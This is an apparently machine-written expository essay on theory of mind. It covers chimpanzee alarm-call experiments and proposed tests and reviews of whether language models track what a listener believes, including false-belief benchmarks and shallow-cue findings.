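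A chimpanzee might give an alarm call for at least three reasons: it is frightened, it wants its companions to move away, or it wants them to know about the snake. Only the last requires it to think about their minds. Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, argue that the 2012 experiment did not rule out fear. When companions did not know about the snake, the caller had usually only just discovered it, so it may have been more frightened. One comparison avoided this problem by including only callers that already knew about the snake, and these called more to companions that had heard a call than to those that had seen the snake. But a companion that has not seen the snake may walk confidently towards it, and Schel and colleagues suggest that this odd behaviour could alarm the caller.

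Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, answered by replacing the companion with a hidden loudspeaker, which played a group member's call to a chimpanzee walking along a path. The call was either an "alert hoo", which chimpanzees give to threats such as snakes, or a similar-sounding "rest hoo", which is unrelated to danger. A few metres further on, the chimpanzee came across a model snake. The ten chimpanzees tested gave more alert hoos after hearing the rest hoo, which suggested that the caller did not know about the snake, and were also more likely to look back and forth between the snake and the loudspeaker.

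The chimpanzees called more slowly after the rest hoo than after the alert hoo, which is evidence against surprise as the explanation for their behaviour. Hearing the alert hoo might have made them less surprised by the snake, but then they should have called faster after the rest hoo.

Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, tried to control for experience by using a large mechanical spider, which no chimpanzee in the forest could have met before. Nine males each saw it once alone. The second time, three of the five who had company called, compared with one of the four who were alone. This difference was not statistically significant, though those with company looked at the spider for significantly longer. Because none of the companions knew about the spider, the experiment could not show whether their ignorance mattered or only their presence.

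### Penn and Povinelli's objection

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argue that experiments of this sort cannot show that animals think about mental states, even in principle. A chimpanzee cannot see its companion's ignorance and can only infer it from something it can see or hear, such as a log that blocks the companion's view or a rest hoo from down the path. But it could follow a rule that mentions only those cues, and call if the log is in the way or if the last call from down the path was a rest hoo. A chimpanzee following this rule would make the same calls without any belief about its companion's mind.

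*Three Responses to the Logical Problem* makes the general point that every mindreading hypothesis has a matching behaviour-reading hypothesis, on which the animal relies on the same cues. *Snipping or Editing?* discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's version, in which the behaviour-reading hypothesis looks simpler. On both hypotheses, a chimpanzee forms beliefs about another's behaviour and then acts, but on the mindreading hypothesis, the chimpanzee also forms beliefs about the other's mind in between.

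Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, replies using Penn and Povinelli's own definition, which says that a mindreader has an internal variable that reliably varies with another's mental state and that it can use to infer that state. Psychologists test for such a variable with two of John Stuart Mill's methods. First they change what someone can see, keep the rest of the scene as constant as possible, and check whether the animal reacts. Since this always changes some visible cue as well, they then produce the same mental state in many different ways. Chimpanzees treat a person as unable to see an object when he faces away from it, when he faces it with his eyes shut, and when his eyes are open but a barrier blocks his view. These scenes have little in common except that the person cannot see the object.

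Chimpanzees failed such tests in the 1990s. Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that young chimpanzees seemed to respond to particular cues and not to whether someone could see them. Most psychologists accepted this interpretation until experiments with more natural tasks gave different results.

A sceptic can still combine all the cues into one long rule. Halina answers that the same move works against any scientific claim about something unobservable. Physicists infer electrons from instrument readings, and someone could always replace the electrons with a long list of generalisations about those readings. Philosophers call this the theoretician's dilemma, and we don't expect physicists to solve it before they can have evidence for electrons. *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* similarly treats Penn and Povinelli's problem as one case of the more general difficulty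 of telling whether a state represents something distant or only the evidence for it. It adds that the two sides do not agree on what counts as representing anything.

The long rule also looks less simple as evidence accumulates. Suppose five cues show that a companion is ignorant, and a chimpanzee responds to each by calling, waiting, looking back and forth, and moving to where it can see both the snake and its companion. Linking each cue directly to each of these four responses takes twenty connections. If the cues all lead to a single internal state, which then leads to the four responses, nine are enough.

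Another reply is to test animals in situations for which they can't have learned a rule about others' behaviour. In one such test, an animal finds out for itself whether it can see through an unfamiliar barrier, and researchers check whether it then expects the same to be true for others. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed this test. The result gives no reason to think dogs do more than read behaviour, but it shows that evidence can bear on the dispute.

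The replies do not settle how much chimpanzees understand. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* notes that Josep Call and Michael Tomasello concluded in 2008 that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably do not understand false beliefs. Later results have challenged the second conclusion. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses an experiment in which great apes passed a false-belief test designed for infants, which measures where the subject looks. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) found that apes helped people differently depending on whether the people were mistaken. Heyes writes in *Animal mindreading* that many enthusiasts for this research have become sceptics.

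### Rival explanations for a language model

A language model's only cues about a reader are in the text it receives, so for any belief it might have about the reader, a rule about words in that text could produce the same behaviour. Such rules are more plausible for models than for chimpanzees, because a model's training text includes a vast number of messages that people wrote for particular readers. But researchers can change one sentence of a model's input, keep the rest the same, and run each trial without the model remembering the last one, which they can't do with a wild chimpanzee.

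Suppose the doctor asks a chatbot to write to her patient, and it writes that the cancer has spread, without using the word "positive". The chatbot could have done this in at least four ways without having a belief about what the patient will understand.

The chatbot may have matched its style to a type of reader, which a model trained on patient leaflets could do. If so, it would write the same letter to a retired pathologist.

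A chatbot may have copied wording that people had already fitted to their readers. Many doctors have told patients that a cancer has spread, and some avoided the word "positive" because they had seen patients misunderstand it. A chatbot that reproduces their phrases benefits from their beliefs about patients without having any of its own. Such copying is harder to detect than a general style, because the copied phrase may suit the particular patient very well.

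The doctor may also have told the chatbot what to do. If she wrote "he'll think 'positive' is good news, so don't say it", the belief about the patient was hers. A standing instruction from the developer to explain all medical terms could also lead the chatbot to explain "positive", whatever it believed about the patient.

Finally, the chatbot may have projected its own knowledge onto the patient. Dennett raised a similar worry about the chimpanzee that solved the problem herself. If the chatbot finds "has spread" clear and assumes that whatever is clear to it is clear to everyone, it will get this case right by luck, but it will make egocentric errors when the reader lacks something it knows.

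More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer. A chatbot might copy the layout of a hospital letter, follow an instruction about jargon, and otherwise write as if the reader knew what it knows.

### Behaviour that would count against the rivals

Several kinds of behaviour would be hard for one or more of these rivals to explain.

**The chatbot's wording changes when only the hearer's information changes.** In one version of a request, a nurse explained to the patient yesterday what "positive nodes" meant. In the other, she explained it to the man in the next bed while the patient was out of the room. If the chatbot explains the phrase only in the second version, the difference can't be due to the type of reader, the instructions or the chatbot's medical knowledge, because these are the same in both. The chatbot might still be copying how people write to someone who has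 missed an explanation.

**The model foresees misreadings and prevents them.** A warning that "positive" is not good news is weak evidence of this, since many leaflets contain one. The evidence is stronger if the possible misreading comes from this conversation. Suppose the patient has mentioned that his surgeon and his dentist are both called Dr Shah, and the chatbot has to tell him that the surgeon will ring on Monday. If the chatbot assumed he already knew which Dr Shah it meant, it would have no reason to add "your surgeon".

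**The model's forecasts agree with its choice of words.** Researchers can ask the model, in a separate conversation, how a patient will interpret a sentence, then compare that forecast with the wording it chose. A model could do well on both tasks even if the two skills were unrelated. Suppose it chooses the better of two wordings in 80 cases out of 100 and correctly forecasts the patient's interpretation in 80. If the skills were unrelated, its wording would fit its forecast in about 68 cases: 64 where both were right and 4 where both were wrong. If they fit in 96, the model probably uses the same information about the patient for both tasks, unless the same cases are simply harder for both. The most informative cases are those in which the model's forecast is wrong and it chooses the wording that would have been best if the forecast were right.

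**The skill carries over to new formats.** This test applies Mill's second method to language models. If a model takes account of what a patient has missed in a letter, it should also do so in a phone script, a set of directions or a comment in a computer program. A model that is only copying should succeed where its training text contains similar examples and fail elsewhere, and models have failed on slightly altered versions of familiar stories. But a new format is a useful test only if what the hearer knows still differs from what the model knows. Otherwise a model that assumes the hearer knows whatever it knows will pass in every format.

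**The behaviour appears without prompting.** Asking a model "What does Ann think is in the box?" signals that Ann's beliefs matter. Evidence is better if the model adjusts its words when asked only to pass on a message. Tiehen goes further and requires a model to use theory of mind pervasively.

| Behaviour | Counts most against | Could still result from |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changes when only the hearer's information changes | Matching a type of reader; following an instruction; projecting its own knowledge | Copying how people write to someone who missed something |
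| Misreadings foreseen and prevented | Projecting its own knowledge | Copying a stock warning |
| Forecasts agree with wording | Matching a type of reader; copying wording alone | A single rule about the text that produces both answers |
| Skill carries over to new formats | Copying | Projection, if the hearer knows what the model knows |
| Appears without prompting | Following an instruction | Copying considerate writers |

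None of these behaviours excludes every rival, so a good test has to combine several of them.

### A test with two boxes

Two identical, unlabelled boxes stand on a shelf, and Ann has to fetch a contract from the one on the right. Her team calls the left box "draft" and the right box "final". A manager then swaps the nicknames, so the box with the contract is now "draft". A language model that works for the team knows about the swap and where the contract is. It has to complete the message "Open the ___ box" with one of the two nicknames and cannot add anything else. Ann will open whichever box she thinks the model means.

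The story has three versions:

1. Ann saw the swap and knows that the model was told about it.
2. Ann missed the swap.
3. Ann saw the swap but wrongly thinks that the model missed it.

In the first version, Ann and the model both use the new names, so the model should write "draft". In the second, Ann still thinks the right-hand box is called "final", so "draft" would send her to the wrong one. The model has to write "final", even though that name is out of date.

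The third version is harder, because Ann is not mistaken about the boxes. She knows that the right-hand box is now called "draft", but she expects the model to keep using the old names. If she reads "draft", she will think it means the left-hand box. The model should therefore write "final" when it means the right-hand box, even though that is no longer the box's name.

The best answer in the second version depends on a second-order belief, that Ann believes the right-hand box is called "final". In the third, it depends on a third-order belief, that Ann believes the *model* believes this. Models with different limitations would produce different patterns:

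| Version | Egocentric wording | Tracks only what Ann knows about the boxes | Tracks also what Ann believes about the speaker | Has lost track of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann saw the swap and knows the model was told | draft | draft | draft | final |
| 2. Ann missed the swap | draft | final | final | final |
| 3. Ann thinks the model missed it | draft | draft | final | final |

Researchers should score the whole pattern instead of counting correct answers. A model that has lost track of the swap gets two out of three right, the same score as a model that tracks what Ann knows about the boxes. A model that guesses has an even chance on each answer, so it gets all three right one time in eight.

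The design deals with most of the rivals. Ann is the same type of reader throughout, the request never changes, and egocentric wording produces a different pattern. The training text is unlikely to contain this story. But Penn and Povinelli's objection still applies. A model could get all three right by following the rule "if the story says that somebody missed the swap, use the old name", without considering who missed it or what Ann thinks. Two more versions would expose this:

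4. Ann saw the swap and knows that the model was told, but her colleague Ben missed it.
5. Ann saw the swap and at first thought that the model had missed it, but she has since learnt that it was told.

The right answer in both is "draft", while the rule gives "final".

In half the stories, the box with the contract should end up named "final", so that a preference for one word cannot produce the right pattern. In a separate conversation, researchers should ask the model which box has which name now, to check that it has followed the story. They should also ask, for each word, which box Ann will open if she reads it. If the model writes "draft" in the third version, it may have missed what Ann thinks about it, or noticed this but expected her to follow the new names anyway. Her choice is not completely certain, so researchers should have people play Ann and see what they do. They could also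 compare the model's choices with those of a formal model of a speaker, which calculates how a listener would interpret each word.

Changing the model's goal would make the test stricter. If the model must keep Ann away from the contract and she trusts its message, the best answers to the first three versions become final, draft, draft. A model that relies on beliefs about Ann should be able to use them for either goal.

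### How much a result is worth

The likelihood ratio is one way to measure how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither hypothesis, and a ratio of 10 means the result is ten times as likely if the first is true.

All the probabilities that follow are invented. Suppose that a model with any of the strategies above follows it correctly in 90% of cases and slips in the other 10%, and that its slips are independent of each other. If it tracks everything Ann believes, its chance of getting the first three versions right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If it tracks only what she knows about the boxes, it has to slip in the third version and nowhere else, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The ratio between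 the two is 9. The same calculation for the other rivals gives:

| Hypothesis | Chance of getting versions 1–3 right | Likelihood ratio | Chance of getting versions 1–5 right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks what Ann believes, including about the speaker | 73% | – | 59% | – |
| Guesses | 12.5% | 5.8 | 3.1% | 19 |
| Tracks only what Ann knows about the boxes | 8.1% | 9 | 6.6% | 9 |
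| Egocentric wording | 0.9% | 81 | 0.7% | 81 |
| Uses the old name if anybody missed the swap | 73% | 1 | 0.7% | 81 |

Getting the first three versions right is therefore strong evidence against egocentric wording, but no evidence against the rule about missing the swap. The two extra versions can provide evidence against that rule, though they don't distinguish a model that tracks everything Ann believes from one that tracks only what she knows about the boxes.

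We multiply the ratio by the odds we gave before the test to get the odds after it. Suppose we thought there was a 20% chance that the model tracks Ann's beliefs and an 80% chance that it guesses, which is odds of 1 to 4. After it gets the first three versions right, the odds are about 5.8 to 4, or a 59% probability that it tracks her beliefs. If the only alternative were the rule about missing the swap, instead of guessing, the probability would stay at 20%.

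Penn and Povinelli's objection amounts to the claim that some rule about cues always has a ratio of 1. That is true if we can write the rule after seeing the results. But many other rules would have seemed just as natural beforehand and predicted different results, so any particular rule should start with low odds. A rule deserves more attention if someone proposed it in advance or if the training text would obviously teach it.

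Multiplying the ratios from many similar stories can overstate the evidence, because a shortcut that works for one story may work for them all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with beliefs about its audience has a 90% chance of handling stories about renamed boxes, and a model without them has a 20% chance of having picked up a shortcut that works for such stories. If the model gets one story right, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. If it gets ten right and we treat them as independent, the ratio is 4.5 to the tenth power, or about 3.4 million.

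But the stories are not independent if they differ only in the names of the people and the colour of the boxes, because a shortcut that works for the first will work for the rest. In the extreme case, a model that gets one story right is certain to get all ten right. The chance of ten correct answers is then still 90% on one hypothesis and 20% on the other, and the ratio is still 4.5. The repetitions therefore don't help to rule out the shortcut, though they do make guessing less likely, since a model that guesses has to be lucky every time.

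A different kind of test adds more evidence. Suppose the model also has to direct a visitor to a meeting room that has moved, and a model without beliefs about its audience has a 20% chance of having a shortcut for that task. If the model passes both tests, the combined ratio is 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. This assumes the two shortcuts are independent. If the developers trained the model on both kinds of question, it may have learnt both shortcuts together, and the second pass would add much less.

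## Tests that ask about characters in stories

Most published tests of theory of mind in language models consist of a short story and a question about what one of the characters thinks or will do. Psychologists wrote these stories for children in the 1980s, and researchers have since rewritten them for models many times.

### Sally, Anne and the ice-cream van

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The children had to point to the cupboard where Maxi would look. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), none of the three- to four-year-olds chose the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

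Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the Sally-Anne version in 1985. An experimenter acts it out with two dolls:

1. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back.
4. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket, but a child who considers only where the marble is will choose the box. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. A child who gets these questions wrong has lost track of the story, so her answer about Sally is little evidence of whether she understands what Sally believes. Most children pass at about age four.

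Perner and Wimmer published a second-order version in 1985:

1. John and Mary are in the park with an ice-cream man, who says he will be there all afternoon. Mary goes home to get money.
2. The man changes his mind and tells John that he is driving to the church.
3. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too. John does not know this.
4. John later calls at Mary's house and hears that she has gone to buy an ice cream.
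5. The experimenter asks where John thinks Mary has gone.

The right answer is the park. John and Mary both know that the van is at the church, and the only mistake in the story is John's belief about what Mary believes. A child who reports where the van is, or where Mary thinks it is, will say the church. Perner and Wimmer found that children could answer correctly from about six or seven if the experimenter made the task as easy as possible.

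### The first results for language models

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass such tests about as well as nine-year-olds, and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of Kosinski's stories, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model gave the same answer.

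Kosinski's final version appeared in 2024. A research assistant who did not know his hypothesis had written forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old would, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). To solve a task, a model had to answer correctly for all eight versions of the story, including some in which the character was not mistaken. Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on several tests, including false-belief stories.

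Newer models make few mistakes on the original tests. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave three first-order and three second-order stories of the Sally-Anne type to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude. Grok 3 mini made the only mistake, on a second-order question. But *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) notes that even the best models still perform below human level on harder tests.

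### Questions with many layers of belief

Street and colleagues compared models with adults on questions involving more layers of mental states. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, about everyday matters such as rivalry at work or an affair. Each story came with twenty statements to judge true or false. Ten were about mental states, from the second to the sixth order, counting the reader's own belief. The other ten were about facts and were similarly complicated, which helped show whether mistakes came from the mental states or from the long sentences.

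For comparison, Street and colleagues recruited 29,259 adults in the United Kingdom whose first language was English. Each adult read one story and judged one statement, so nobody could improve with practice. The five models also judged each statement separately. The researchers counted a model's answer as "true" or "false" according to which word it gave the higher probability.

Across all the statements about mental states, adults scored 90%, GPT-4 89% and Google's Flan-PaLM 84%. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, and an older Google model, LaMDA, called every statement true. Adults, GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM did better on the factual statements than on those about mental states.

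The next table gives the scores at each order. The last column, from an audit by You and colleagues, gives the effective order, which counts distinct events instead of layers of wording.

| Order (Street and colleagues' count) | GPT-4 | Adults | Mean effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 93% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 73% | 82% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 82% | 98% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 93% | 82% | 2.0 |

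The sixth-order result attracted the most attention because Street and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had exceeded adult performance. The evidence is thin. The test had only 14 statements at that order, each presented in four ways. GPT-4 judged 52 of the 56 correctly and adults judged 46, a difference that was not statistically significant in Street and colleagues' own test. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and adults was at the fifth order, where adults did better.

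Street and colleagues scored adults as a group, counting them as right about a statement if more than half judged it correctly. If 60% of adults had been right about every statement, the adult score would have been 100%. The results therefore compare GPT-4 with a majority vote, which usually does better than a typical adult.

An audit by You and colleagues suggests that the sixth-order statements are not as deep as they look. Street and colleagues counted every mental-state verb in a statement, including verbs that are side by side rather than nested. In other cases, the story states the nested belief outright, so a reader only has to find the sentence. You and colleagues found no statement with an effective order above three, though they used a language model to mark the relevant events, so their figures may contain errors. By comparison, Perner and Wimmer's question about John has an effective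 order of two. John's belief about the van depends on what the man told him later, while his belief about Mary's belief depends on what they both heard in the park.

Other tests have the same weakness. In Hi-ToM, a set of stories from 2023, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions needed four distinct events. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the answer to a question with fewer layers, or was the object's actual location.

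You and colleagues therefore wrote questions in which each layer depends on a different event. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol did best, with 92% and 32.5%. When the models could think at length before answering, their fourth-order average rose to 60.5%. Two smaller models often gave the answer that would have been right for a question with fewer layers.

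People also struggled in a small pilot, answering a third of the questions correctly overall and about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders. Their scores are not directly comparable with the models' because the models could in effect reread the story and the people could not. But if most people fail a test, a model's failure on it does not show that the model lacks an ordinary human ability.

First- and second-order questions matter more for whether models have beliefs about an audience, because lying and irony seem to require only the beliefs that those questions test for. The four models averaged 90% on first-order questions and 62% on second-order ones when You and colleagues asked them to reason step by step about stories in prose. The second-order average is well below the nearly perfect scores in de Haan and colleagues' second-order stories, so success on the familiar plot does not carry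 over fully to more complicated ones. However, You and colleagues built all their stories from only ten basic plots, and a model that has trouble with one plot may fail every version of it.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

Many textbooks and articles describe the Sally-Anne test, so a model could answer "the basket" because that word usually follows the story. De Haan and colleagues found that models' reasoning sometimes describes a story as a classic false-belief test.

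A model may have seen a test's stories in training, so researchers usually write new ones, as Kosinski and Street et al. did. This works only until someone publishes the stories and a developer trains a later model on them. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models, including several from the OLMo family, whose developers publish the training data. They used 192 passages that Sean Trott and others had written in 2023, made up of 12 stories in 16 versions each. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The passage breaks off before the name of a place, and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to "garage" and "fridge". The versions differ in whether David sees the move, how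 the last sentence begins, which place the passage mentions first and which it mentions last.

The largest OLMo 2 model gave the right answer in 98% of the passages in which David was mistaken and the last sentence said what he "thinks". It cannot have memorised those answers, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and did not find the passages.

A model that passes a false-belief test with new objects and places may still have learned only the plot. Someone puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the model must say that the first person will look in the original place. A model that has read many such stories could apply this pattern to wine and garages as easily as to marbles and baskets. Newer sets of tests include other kinds of story. *CogToM* (2026), for example, has 8,513 items covering 46 tasks, some of them about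 lies, hidden emotions or what a speaker implies. This variety makes it harder to succeed with one pattern, but a model could have learned a pattern for each task.

### Shallow cues

A model that relies on a pattern should make mistakes when the pattern doesn't match what the character believes. The simplest example is a story in which the character sees the object move.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same 192 passages to 41 models with publicly available weights. David sees the move in half the passages, so a model that always chose the first place would score 50%. The models averaged 56%, and only 14 were reliably more likely to choose the new place when David had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5%, while 613 people who each completed one passage scored 82.7%. Scores tended to rise by about eight percentage points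 for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, which might have scored higher.

The wording of the last sentence also mattered. Models were more likely to choose the garage after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David goes to get the wine from the". This is probably because people tend to say "thinks" rather than "knows" when they doubt what someone believes or know it to be false. A model could learn this pattern from ordinary text without learning anything about who saw what.

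Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for OLMo 2 show how much this can distort a score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of the first phase of training for models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

| Does David see the move? | Last sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "David goes to get..." | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
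| No | "David thinks..." | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Yes | "David goes to get..." | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Yes | "David thinks..." | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

If the 13-billion-parameter model had been tested only on passages in which David is mistaken and the last sentence contains "thinks", it would have scored 94%, better than people. When the matching passages in which David sees the move are included, its average is 56%, barely better than guessing. The largest model did much better without the word "thinks", scoring 83% when David was mistaken and 75% when he was not. The word therefore explains many of the largest model's mistakes, but not all of its correct answers depend on it.

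Further training with human feedback and instructions reduced the effect of "thinks" somewhat, while training models to reason increased it. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word directly, so the reasoning models could not reason first.

Marta moved the wine out of the garage herself, so she cannot be mistaken about where it is. But Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model favoured the garage after "Marta thinks". It was also more inclined to choose the garage for Marta when David had missed the move. The model could say where the wine was at the beginning and end of the story, but it was often wrong about who had first put it in the garage. Its correct answers about David probably did not come from a coherent picture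 of who had done and seen what.

Altering stories, as Ullman did, is another way to test whether models rely on shallow cues. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* that every model they tested did much worse on altered stories. Asking the models to reason step by step helped overall but made them less accurate on some kinds of alteration. In 2025 Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that models would find difficult. GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B answered none. Because the program selected difficult stories, these figures show serious weaknesses but don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

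De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because models may have been trained on his originals. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake now believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there. Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions about altered stories with reasoning on, and on four with it off.

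Nearly every model failed on two kinds of altered story. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. The flower is never inside anything, so Adu should see where it is when he comes back. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that Claude made this mistake because it couldn't picture the room, not because it misunderstood minds. This defence is generally reasonable, because altered stories often require knowledge of glass, labels or furniture as well as of beliefs. But Claude's explanation suggests that the familiar plot also influenced its answer. A person who noticed that the flower was in plain view would not need to know about false-belief tests to answer correctly.

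People also make some of these mistakes. Strachan and colleagues found that adults sometimes fail altered stories, and Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" affects people about as much as it affects the average model. In the same study, however, people responded more strongly than any model to whether David saw the move. Shallow cues therefore explain much of what the smaller OLMo models did, but less of the performance of reasoning models, which pass most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 failed. De Haan and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that reasoning models find solutions more reliably, not that they reason about minds in a new way. That difference may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether a model keeps track of what Jake believes.

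### A different mechanism

Even if a model answered every question about the stories correctly, it might do so in a way that has little in common with human understanding. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, points out that researchers disagree on whether a model must match only human behaviour or also the computations behind it.

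There is some evidence that language models process false beliefs differently from people. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined a model that uses many of the same components for false beliefs, out-of-date photographs and variables in computer code. In people, by contrast, one region of the brain responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs.

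Street and colleagues reply that working differently from humans is not by itself a reason to deny that a model has an ability, as long as the model's own process is general and robust enough. This seems right. A photograph of the basket and Sally's belief about it can both be out of date, and a mechanism that detects this could help a model represent her belief. Sahin and colleagues also leave open whether the model has other mechanisms that deal only with beliefs. Neither interpretationism nor representationalism requires a believer's inner workings to resemble a brain's.

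A study by You and colleagues provides an extreme example of a different mechanism. A language model listed who learned what in each story, and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then looked up the answers. When people supplied the correct lists for 90 of the questions, the program answered all 90 correctly. The program followed fixed rules and would be useless for anything else, so a perfect score on such questions does not require a general understanding of minds.

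A more serious objection is that a model may have no single understanding of minds, human or otherwise. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* by presenting the same problem in two settings.

In the first setting, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what Jason believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and the model predicts which container he will open. He should normally choose the box, because it is closer, and walk to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes. Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents. A formal model of how people reason about such choices fitted its answers better than simpler models that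 ignored Jason's beliefs, his tastes or the distance.

The second setting was a film festival. One film starts in five minutes and another in ninety, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every combination matches one in the first setting, with the earlier film in place of the nearer box. The full human model still fitted GPT-4o's answers best, but less well than before. The correlation between GPT-4o's answers to matching questions in the two settings was only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

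Muchovej and colleagues then reversed the task. They told GPT-4o what the character had done and asked what he believed or liked. Its answers were often inconsistent with its earlier predictions, even within one setting. For example, a model would be inconsistent if it concluded from Jason's choice that he disliked apples, but predicted that someone who disliked apples would choose the other container.

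The comparison between the settings is less conclusive than it seems, because waiting for a later film may put someone off more than walking fifty steps. A person with a coherent understanding might therefore also answer matching questions differently, and Muchovej and colleagues do not report how well people's answers would correlate between the settings. The inconsistency within each setting is harder to explain away. It supports Tiehen's view that a model can do well on tests without a causal theory of mental states, at least for the version of GPT-4o that Muchovej and colleagues tested in November 2024. They expect other models to be similar but did not test any. GPT-4o's conclusions about what a character believed agreed fairly well between the two settings (a correlation of 0.78), but its conclusions about what he liked hardly agreed (0.18). A speaker who wants to avoid a misunderstanding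 depends mostly on conclusions about belief.

### What a perfect score leaves out

A model may reason about Sally's mind to predict where she will look, but Sally is not its audience. It can answer correctly without considering how the person who asked will understand the word "basket".

Suppose a chatbot reads a story in which a doctor tells a patient with no medical training that his lymph nodes are "positive". Asked what the patient will think, the chatbot may answer that he will take it as good news. But when a doctor asks it to write to a real patient, it may use the same word. Its answer about the story shows that it can work out the misunderstanding when asked, but not that it uses this ability to choose its own words. Street and colleagues mention a similar gap in autistic people, who often succeed when a test prompts them to think about someone's mind but find it hard to do so spontaneously.

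Stories also make the relevant facts easy to find. The writer mentions that Sally left the room because the answer depends on it. In a long conversation, a patient may mention in passing that he missed an appointment, and the chatbot has to infer that he never heard the surgeon's explanation. It also has to work out what he believes about the chatbot itself, such as whether he thinks it has seen his scan, which the Sally-Anne story doesn't test because none of its characters have beliefs about the model.

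Sally also already has her belief when the model is asked about it, and nothing the model writes can change that belief. The doctor, however, has to predict what her own words will lead her patient to believe.

A low score can also mislead, by understating ability. The deepest questions from You and colleagues require keeping track of four or five layers of belief, which ordinary conversation rarely requires. The people who got about nine in ten of these questions wrong can presumably still tell when a friend has misunderstood them.

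## Tests in which the model speaks to a hearer who knows less

To test whether a model chooses its words for an audience, researchers have to give it a listener, preferably one that lacks some of the model's information. Many use reference games, in which the speaker, or director, knows which of several objects is the target, and the listener, or matcher, has to pick it out from the speaker's description. Researchers can hide an object from one player, or have the same two players repeat the game, and see how the descriptions change.

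### How people speak to a partner

The players rely on their common ground and add to it as they talk. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) describes this process, called grounding, as speakers and listeners negotiating and refining a shared understanding. In 1986 Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied it by having pairs of people match the same objects over several rounds. The pairs' descriptions got shorter over the rounds.

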